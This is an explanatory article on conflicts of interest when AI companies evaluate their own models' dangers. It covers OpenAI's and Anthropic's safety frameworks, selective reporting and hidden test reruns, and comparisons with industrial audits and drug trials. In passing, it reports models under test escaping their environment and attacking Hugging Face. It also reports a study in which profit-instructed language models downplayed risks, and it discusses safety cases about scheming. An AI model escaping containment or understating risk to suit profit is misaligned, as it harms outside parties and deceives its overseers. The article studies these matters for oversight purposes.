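# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' own risk evaluations, and the dismissal of ethics and safety staff

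## What is in-house risk evaluation, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

In-house risk evaluation is a company's own assessment of the dangers of an AI model it has built. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, test new models for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They write up the results, judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and then decide whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model. This decision creates a conflict of interest because the company earns money from releasing the model.

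The company that makes a model also usually employs the people best placed to notice that the model is dangerous or that a test was poor, and it can dismiss them. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers at several companies, including Google and OpenAI, lost their jobs after raising concerns about their employers' AI. The companies and the researchers usually disagree about why.

### The definition

The usual account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine and goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, distinguishes primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose of a professional activity, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of research. Secondary interests are the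 other things that a person or an institution may want from the activity, typically money, but also promotion, recognition or favours for friends. A conflict of interest exists when there is good reason to believe that the circumstances create a substantial risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing a judgement about the primary one. In a risk evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate assessment of how dangerous the model is.

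Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not that happens, so identifying one does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. If a secondary interest does prevail, the offence is a separate one, such as negligence or scientific misconduct, and it needs its own evidence. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, in which a committee of the US National Academies built on Thompson's work, calls the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional."

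Thompson rejects two replies that people often give when told they have a conflict of interest. The first is that money would never sway them, but outsiders can rarely establish what motivated a decision, and the person who made it may not fully know either. The second is that critics should judge the decision and ignore the finances, but most people affected by the decision cannot check it, and experts who could may only manage to do so after the damage is done. This last problem applies with some force to AI, since the public cannot rerun a company's bioweapons tests on an unreleased model.

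Conflicts also come in degrees. According to Thompson, a conflict is more likely to distort a judgement if the secondary interest is large, if the tie is long and close, and if the person has wide discretion. It is more serious if the possible harm is great and widespread, and if nobody independent can review the decision.

### From test to release

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework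 requires it to halt further development. OpenAI set these thresholds itself and can revise them. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework as its model GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI first runs automated capability tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers are meant to draw out everything a capable attacker could get from the model, which is known as elicitation. They therefore use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available supporting software. Even so, under the framework, the result counts as a lower bound on the model's ability. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

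The leads for the three areas report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, a spokesperson told The Next Web for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson disputed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to a July 2026 staff memo by chief research officer Mark Chen that WIRED saw. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Glaese's post was new and put safety and research under a single leader. The people who test OpenAI's models for danger therefore answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

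Based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

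A second round of tests covers the safeguards. Testers check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests when users try to trick it, and whether monitoring would catch misuse in time. They also look at what would happen if the model itself acted against its developers' intentions.

The next step is a written judgement. A Capabilities Report sets out the test results. A Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could occur, describes the measures against each possibility, and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for compliance with Californian and EU rules, adds a justification for accepting that risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. By late September 2026 OpenAI wanted this kind of documentation earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring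 structured safety documentation for any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to continue.

The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and it can ask for more evidence. It considers the scores but is not bound by them, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment". This is discretion in Thompson's sense. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The framework commits the group to recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group cannot block a release, and the leadership may decide without it.

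OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, but had not disclosed who made that decision when The Next Web wrote about it. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in 2024, can review decisions and demand information, but the framework does not require either body's consent beforehand.

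Outsiders learn about the process mainly from the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its risk tests and safeguards. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results in each area and its reasons for deploying, but it may redact or summarise this information. It released Astra with a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, as OpenAI had planned, only a group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. The card can change after launch, and OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September.

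Other developers work in broadly the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, says that internal teams typically assess capabilities first and then safeguards. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in the safety framework of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

At least on paper, this chain lacks a permanent reviewer inside the company who answers to the board. Listed companies and banks normally have one, called internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose the same for AI developers. They saw little evidence that existing checks covered compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

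### The interests at stake

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026 and that the company was preparing to go public. That revenue is roughly $110 million a day. Delaying a release puts only part of it at risk, because existing products continue to sell.

AI companies sometimes accept the costs of caution despite their interest in speed, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. It discovered that models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most a few hours of revenue.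 The lasting costs look higher, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Rivals add to the pressure. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, and Chen wrote in the memo to OpenAI's staff that "release cycles have come down greatly". Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first two conditions.

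The sums are smaller for an individual, but they may matter more. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so both testers and executives gain when the company's value rises, and a stock market listing makes the shares easier to sell. Thompson recommends measuring a financial interest against the usual income of the profession. By that measure, shares worth several years' salary are a large interest, even if they are a tiny fraction of the company.

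The interests differ along the way from test to release:

| Step | Who acts at OpenAI | Secondary interests most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Area leads under the head of safety | The release date, since thorough elicitation takes time |
| Safeguard tests | Safety teams | The cost of monitoring; customers' dislike of refusals |
| Written judgement | Staff who prepare the two reports | Promotion; standing with managers who want to launch |
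| Internal review | Safety Advisory Group | Reappointment by the leadership; shares |
| Release decision | Chief executive or designee | Revenue, rivals, the price of shares at a listing |
| System card | The company | Reputation with customers, investors and regulators |

Some reasons for a quick release are not secondary interests. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, and a delay may leave defenders exposed for longer. Thompson treats a clash between two such public purposes as an ordinary ethical dilemma, in which neither has priority in advance. At an AI company, however, the public benefit and the profit are both reasons to release early. An executive may sincerely cite the public benefit while being partly influenced by the profit, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether this had happened.

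### Why companies evaluate their own models

AI companies evaluate their own models mainly because they have access that outsiders lack. Before release, only the developer has the model, including the version that almost never refuses. Only the developer has the full logs of what the model did in training, and its staff know how they built the system. The Frontier Model Forum makes this last point and adds that few outside organisations can yet test such models rigorously and securely. Its members have a stake in that conclusion, but outside assessors do face practical obstacles. To repeat a test properly, they may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules.

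Some dangers also arise before there is a product to inspect, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore begins with containing models during research and then covers monitoring their use inside the company, two stages that an evaluation starting at release would miss.

Thompson allows for cases like this. A scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent may have to help design the clinical trial because nobody else knows enough to make the results valid, and accepting the conflict then serves the primary interest.

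The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected comments from critics of self-assessment for *AI System Evaluations* (2024). The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, objected that certification generally shows only that a developer followed a set of guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. The agency recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems.

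The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company's access and expertise are good reasons for it to run the tests, but much weaker reasons for it to set the thresholds, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decide on release, because those steps depend less on technical knowledge that only the developer has. They are also the steps where the company has the most discretion and its financial interests matter most.

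### Ethics staff, safety staff and dismissal

Two groups of employees study the harms of a company's AI. Ethics staff work on harms to people and society, such as bias against a group of users. Safety staff work on dangerous capabilities, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and loss of control. In 2026, OpenAI had a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and a head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Both had left by mid-August, Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

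The difference affects what an employee can achieve by raising a warning. The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A safety researcher who finds a capability that could cause such harm can set off the formal steps described above. The framework has no threshold for unfair treatment of users, so an ethics researcher who finds it in a model has to persuade managers or publish. Publication may depend on the company's internal approval.

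In both groups, the evaluators work for the company they are evaluating. The company controls their pay and prospects and can dismiss them. Thompson counts review by colleagues as a safeguard only if the reviewers are "genuinely independent and effective", and an employee who fears dismissal is not fully independent. Under OpenAI's framework, however, staff do have a role as a check on the company. Any employee may report suspected violations and request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capability levels.

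A dismissal removes one of the few people with the knowledge to use those rights. It may also have a chilling effect, in which colleagues keep quiet for fear of the same treatment. This can happen even when the company had a sound reason, because colleagues may not know or believe it. But safety staff can still be dismissed for poor work or a breach of confidentiality, so losing a job after giving a warning does not by itself establish that the warning was the cause.

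## How can commercial interests distort a risk evaluation?

A company that releases a dangerous model usually pays for only part of the harm. It can therefore profit from a release that leaves society worse off, and in that case it has a reason to prefer an evaluation that makes the model look safe.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose that releasing a model earns the company 100 and carries a 5% chance of a disaster costing 10,000. The company would bear a tenth of that cost, through compensation and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The expected loss (probability times cost) is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 for society as a whole and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for the company. On average, the company gains 100 − 50 = 50 from the release, while society, including the company, loses 500 − 100 = 400.

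This assumes that the company cares only about its average profit and that nobody else benefits from the model. Users often get more from a product than they pay for it, and if those extra benefits came to more than 400, the release would be good for society too.

With the same sums, release is worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster is below 1%, and for the company if it is below 10%. Their interests conflict only between those two figures. If the risk is 5%, the company could evaluate it accurately and still go ahead with the harmful release. But publishing that figure would give regulators, customers and the company's own staff good grounds to object, so the company would benefit if its evaluators arrived at a figure below 1%. They have a fair amount of room to do so.

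### Where evaluators have discretion

Evaluators begin by choosing which risks to test. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. An honest evaluator could do this unintentionally by reusing the previous model's tests, which are ready to run and make comparison easy. People also test for the dangers they can imagine, and the paper points out that the staff who attack a company's models to find weaknesses are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not think of what a child would do with a chatbot.

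Outsiders can notice that a test is missing if the company or its rivals used to list the risk, but the gap alone doesn't show why the test is missing. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped radiological and nuclear risks in its February 2026 revision. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) found no explanation in the policy for this change. They added that Anthropic may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

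Evaluators also choose how much time and effort to spend on elicitation. More effort usually raises a dangerous-capability score, so every extra day could turn a pass into a fail. An evaluator with a launch date to meet therefore has a reason to stop while the score is low. The choice of task can lower the score too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who expect a model to be safe may test it on stand-in tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability, for example because they are harder than the tasks they stand in for.

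Even the number of attempts allowed can change a model's score. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is more relevant if users can retry and keep the best answer, which they often can.

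Weak elicitation is easiest to see when someone else repeats the test. AI Lab Watch reports that other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to establish that. If nobody can repeat a test, outsiders need to know the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the hours staff spent.

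Someone also has to decide what score counts as dangerous. If a model reaches that threshold, its developers will probably examine the threshold more critically than they otherwise would, and they may well find a real flaw, since the early thresholds were partly guesswork. If they revise it, the revision appears as a dated change in the company's framework. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online and marks the changes in some of them, so readers can see that it revised a danger threshold in May 2026. Williams and Freund found a larger change in the February version, which replaced two thresholds for AI that automates AI research with a single one, set roughly at the higher of the two. Such a change is most suspicious if a model in development was close to the old threshold, but outsiders rarely know whether one was.

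Evaluators must then decide whether to accept a result or run the test again. A bad result can come from a software fault, so rerunning the test is often right, but rerunning only the tests with bad results introduces bias. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts an experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people for whom green meant good news waited much longer before accepting the result. An evaluator who spends a week looking for a bug behind an alarming score, but no time checking a reassuring one, behaves in much the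 same way. The company can check its logs to see how many times it ran the test, but readers can't tell from the published score.

Many results are ambiguous, so their interpretation depends on who has the burden of proof. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

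In that zone, an evaluator will clear the model if they require proof of danger but not if they require proof of safety, and an honest evaluator can choose either standard. The drift would be a move from requiring proof of safety to requiring proof of danger as the launch approaches. OpenAI took the cautious reading in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A shift in standards is hard to detect when a report gives the scores and the verdict without a rule connecting them. AI Lab Watch found that the 2025 reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not explain why the results indicated safety or what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

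Finally, the company decides what to publish and when. It has a good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but an evaluator can easily use the same reason to withhold details that are merely awkward. The company may also leave a test out of a report because it "had problems", or publish the report after the launch because the product was ready first. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. Outsiders can look for such omissions with a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did when it compared three company reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM.

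Checking a report against a checklist reveals missing headings more easily than missing results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. Statistical analysis may not reveal this either. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), a mathematical study of selective reporting in science, proves that some kinds of selection can badly misrepresent the evidence without leaving a detectable trace in the pattern of published results.

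### What hidden reruns do to the evidence

Rerunning tests that give bad results and publishing only the good results can together do considerable damage, even if every published number is true. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If each model is tested once, 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones get a clean result. A model with a clean result therefore has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 760), down from 20% before the test.

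Now suppose the company runs three independent tests on each model and reports only the best result. The probability that all three tests flag a dangerous model is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the other 48.8% of dangerous models, about 98, get at least one clean result. So do 99.9% of the safe models (1 − 0.1³), or about 799. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is now 98 ÷ (98 + 799), or about 11%. A reader who thinks the company ran one test will put it at 5%.

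The answer is the same if the company did not plan to run three tests but repeated the test after each bad result, stopping when it got a clean one or had run three in total.

| What the company ran | What it published | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Nothing | 20% |
| One test | One clean result | 5.3% |
| Three tests, all clean | All three results | 0.3% |
| Three tests | The best result, which was clean | 10.9% |
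| Ten tests | The best result, which was clean | 18.2% |

When a company reports results selectively, a reader learns less from three tests than from one. The worst cases are those in which two tests flagged the model and the third did not. A reader who saw all three results would put the chance of danger at 78%, but a reader who sees only the clean one still puts it at 5%.

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the general rule for statistical tests. If a single result has a probability *a* of looking good by luck, the best of *N* results looks good with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ. Here *a* is 0.2, the chance that a test misses a dangerous model. As *N* grows, nearly every dangerous model gets at least one clean result, and the chance of danger rises back toward the 20% the reader started with.

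The example assumes that the tests err independently. Real reruns often share their flaws, because a test with the wrong questions has the same flaw in every run. If all three runs always gave the same result, the extra ones would add nothing and the chance of danger would stay at about 5%, so the true chance after three hidden runs is probably between 5% and 11%. The example also assumes that everybody knows how common dangerous models are and how often the test is wrong. For new AI models, nobody knows either figure precisely.

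The remedy for selective disclosure is to tell readers how many tests were run. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender that runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, disclosing only the results that suit it. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by disclosing that many results. If the audience is sufficiently unsure of the number, it may suspect that the sender is hiding something, and the sender can lose credibility even when it is hiding nothing.

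In their model, the temptation to hide tests depends on what the audience already believes. If the audience thinks good and bad news are equally likely, one more good result may lead it to act more favourably, so the sender gains by running another test and disclosing it only if it goes well. The sender has nothing to gain if the audience is already convinced enough to do what the sender wants. By this reasoning, hidden tests are most tempting in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes, and an honest company would benefit from announcing its tests in advance, because readers could then take a clean result at face value.

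### Suppression, motivated reasoning and selection

The same distorted report can arise in three ways. One is deliberate suppression, where somebody knows the accurate result and hides it. This is misconduct, and it is what people usually mean when they accuse a company of bias. It is also the easiest of the three to prove, because it normally involves several people and leaves messages, drafts and witnesses.

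Motivated reasoning can distort an evaluation without the evaluator knowing it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. In her account, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and they believe it only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But their preference affects which facts and rules come to mind. Because they don't notice this, they keep an "illusion of objectivity". The theory implies that bias should increase as the evidence becomes more ambiguous, so it is more likely to affect the verdict on a borderline biology score than on a model that plainly breaks into well-defended systems.

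Kunda also reviews a long-standing objection that apparently self-serving conclusions may come from people's prior beliefs rather than their wishes. The objection applies to risk evaluations too. If a company's last ten models were safe, an evaluator may reasonably expect the eleventh to be safe, and someone with no shares in the company might read the results the same way.

People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others, but in experiments that Kunda cites, this helped only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. An evaluator who learns of an outside review after the tests are over may already have formed a view. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* accepts that developers will argue for their own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and recommends appointing experts from inside and outside the company to attack the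 argument.

Motivated reasoning can hurt the company as well. We can combine the two examples if we assume that a dangerous model is certain to cause the disaster. A company that hides two bad results but remembers them can still make the decision that serves its own interest. If its evaluators have instead explained the bad results away, its executives will see a 5.3% risk, expect to lose 53 and release the model to earn 100. But models cleared in this way have an average risk of 10.9%, so the company should expect to lose 109, more than it earns. Executives who care only about profit should therefore want accurate tests, at least for their own use.

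AI models may reason in a similar way. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave language models evidence of risk and instructions to pursue profit. The models identified the same risks as before but rated them as less severe, even when the instructions warned that missing a real risk would be costly. Replacing a human evaluator with a model that helps grade a company's evaluations will therefore not necessarily remove the bias.

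The third cause, selection, can bias an organisation without biasing anyone in it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how selection affected research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Some checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks, while a more cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Manufacturers funded researchers who already preferred the quick method, so these researchers did not change their views for money. With the funding, they published more, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and their method became standard. A large trial later showed that the drugs increased deaths.

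Holman and Bruner also simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each researcher had a method that made a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it was, and all of them followed the evidence honestly. A company gave extra resources to anyone whose method favoured the worse treatment by more than a set margin, and newcomers tended to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the community considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment. When the researchers' methods did not differ at the start, the company's choice of whom to fund had no effect.

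An AI company has more control over its evaluators than a drug manufacturer has over the outside scientists it funds, because it decides whom to hire, promote and dismiss, and whose warnings reach the leadership. If evaluators who find reasons to launch rise faster than those who find reasons to wait, the company will eventually have a team that tends to favour launching, even though its members are sincere. This would be visible only as a pattern in careers over several years, not in any single report, and the pattern would be hard to interpret because people also leave for ordinary reasons. The model describes a scientific community over many rounds of turnover, so it shows that such a shift can happen, but not how quickly it would happen in a company.

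An evaluation may also be poor for reasons unrelated to commercial interests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The reviewers found important gaps, but thought that these reflected the state of the whole field. The direction of the errors can help distinguish inexperience from bias. Inexperienced evaluators should sometimes set a threshold too low or mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one. If nearly all their mistakes favour release, bias becomes more likely. This test does not work for elicitation, because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker whether or not the evaluator is biased.

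### Pressures towards caution

Companies have selfish reasons to be careful too. In the release example, the company earns 100 and the loss is 500, so it would no longer want to release if it had to bear more than a fifth of the loss. Liability for harm can raise its share, but a company cannot pay more than it has. A company worth 1,000 can bear at most a tenth of a loss of 10,000. Liability should therefore be better at preventing moderate harms than the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover.

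Companies protect their reputations by avoiding embarrassment, and Karnofsky says that safety frameworks were designed with this in mind, because a company that has announced a standard will try hard not to miss it in public. He says that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, staff who discussed changing them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This pressure applies mainly to things that outsiders can see, and they usually don't notice if a company spends one week on elicitation instead of three.

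Staff convictions are harder to measure but probably matter. Some companies attract people who are worried about AI, and those people can object, resign or go public. This is another selection effect, but in the opposite direction, and these employees are no less prone to motivated reasoning than their colleagues. A researcher who has spent years warning about a danger may be quick to see it in an ambiguous result.

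A company may even gain by overstating danger, because a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive. *Against credulous AI hype* accuses Anthropic of publicising the abilities of an unreleased model to build excitement before its stock market listing. Outsiders can seldom verify such a claim about motive. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how AI companies make their models' performance look better than it is, though not always on purpose, because performance is hard to measure. A company may want its model to score high in advertisements and low in danger tests. Readers can check for this by comparing the methods used for each. If the model had many attempts and good tools for the advertisement but only one attempt in the danger test, the company may have chosen its methods to suit the audience.

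Which pressure prevails should depend largely on what a company must do once it admits danger. In May 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards that were demanding but achievable, and it added them without proof that they were needed. Under the same policy, the next thresholds would have required it to slow down or pause, potentially for years. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. His admission of pressure is more credible than this reassurance because it goes against his employer's interest.

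Commercial interests will thus probably prevail over caution most often when the evidence is ambiguous, the required response is expensive, rivals are close behind and the harm would fall on strangers. A company is more likely to be cautious if the safeguards are affordable, if outsiders can repeat the tests, or if the harm would quickly reach its own customers and be easy to trace. It is most likely to exaggerate a risk when a warning would cost it little, for instance because it was not ready to sell the model anyway.

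In February 2026 Anthropic tried to relieve the pressure by dropping its commitment to pause. Karnofsky argues that staff can report risks more honestly if a bad finding no longer threatens the whole business. But the finding also has less effect, since Anthropic could now conclude that a risk is unacceptably high and still release the model. Williams and Freund came to think the change was better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably have broken. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

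## What do other industries show about evaluators with a stake in the result?

In several older industries, companies choose, pay or employ the people who check them. Researchers have measured how this affects the findings, in one case by changing the arrangement for about half of the companies.

### False reports and what reduced them

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which measures air and water pollution on three visits and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories, mostly textile plants.

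In the experiment, 240 randomly chosen factories stayed under the old system. The other 233 had auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

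Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%, so 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that figure was 23 percentage points lower, at about 5%.

Auditors probably invented many of the false readings. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings under the old system were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Factories also reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

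Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at factories that had not hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so it is less clear which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was over time and not randomised.

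About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

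Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to more honest reports only where a bad report was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

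### Bias that quality checks miss

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

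Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independent studies find that a product works, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies do. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

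The reviewers could not attribute the gap to badly run studies. Sponsored studies did as well as independent ones on the usual signs of quality, such as proper randomisation and keeping track of patients, and better on blinding, which means hiding who receives the treatment. Sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so some of the bias probably entered when researchers interpreted the data. Cochrane concluded that there was also an industry bias that the standard tools for assessing studies could not explain.

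An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggested that sponsors compare their drugs with unsuitable alternatives and that unfavourable studies go unpublished. A check on the quality of a published study can easily miss both. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the Cochrane authors also mention how the question is framed. There may be a more innocent explanation too, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless it already expects the drug to work.

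More recent research shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry.

Animal studies of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in independent studies, although sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). One possible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether human trials are worth the money, so a misleading result would hurt the company first. If this explanation is right, a company's internal findings may be more reliable than what it publishes.

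### Evaluators who believe their own findings

The Gujarat auditors must often have known their reports were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a conflict of interest also affects what evaluators privately believe.

They first gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. They were probably also on guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned it and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting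 firm that had closed after a criminal conviction.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters their own valuations, with a $3 bonus for being within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. Even with this incentive, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, while the experts' figure was $14 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

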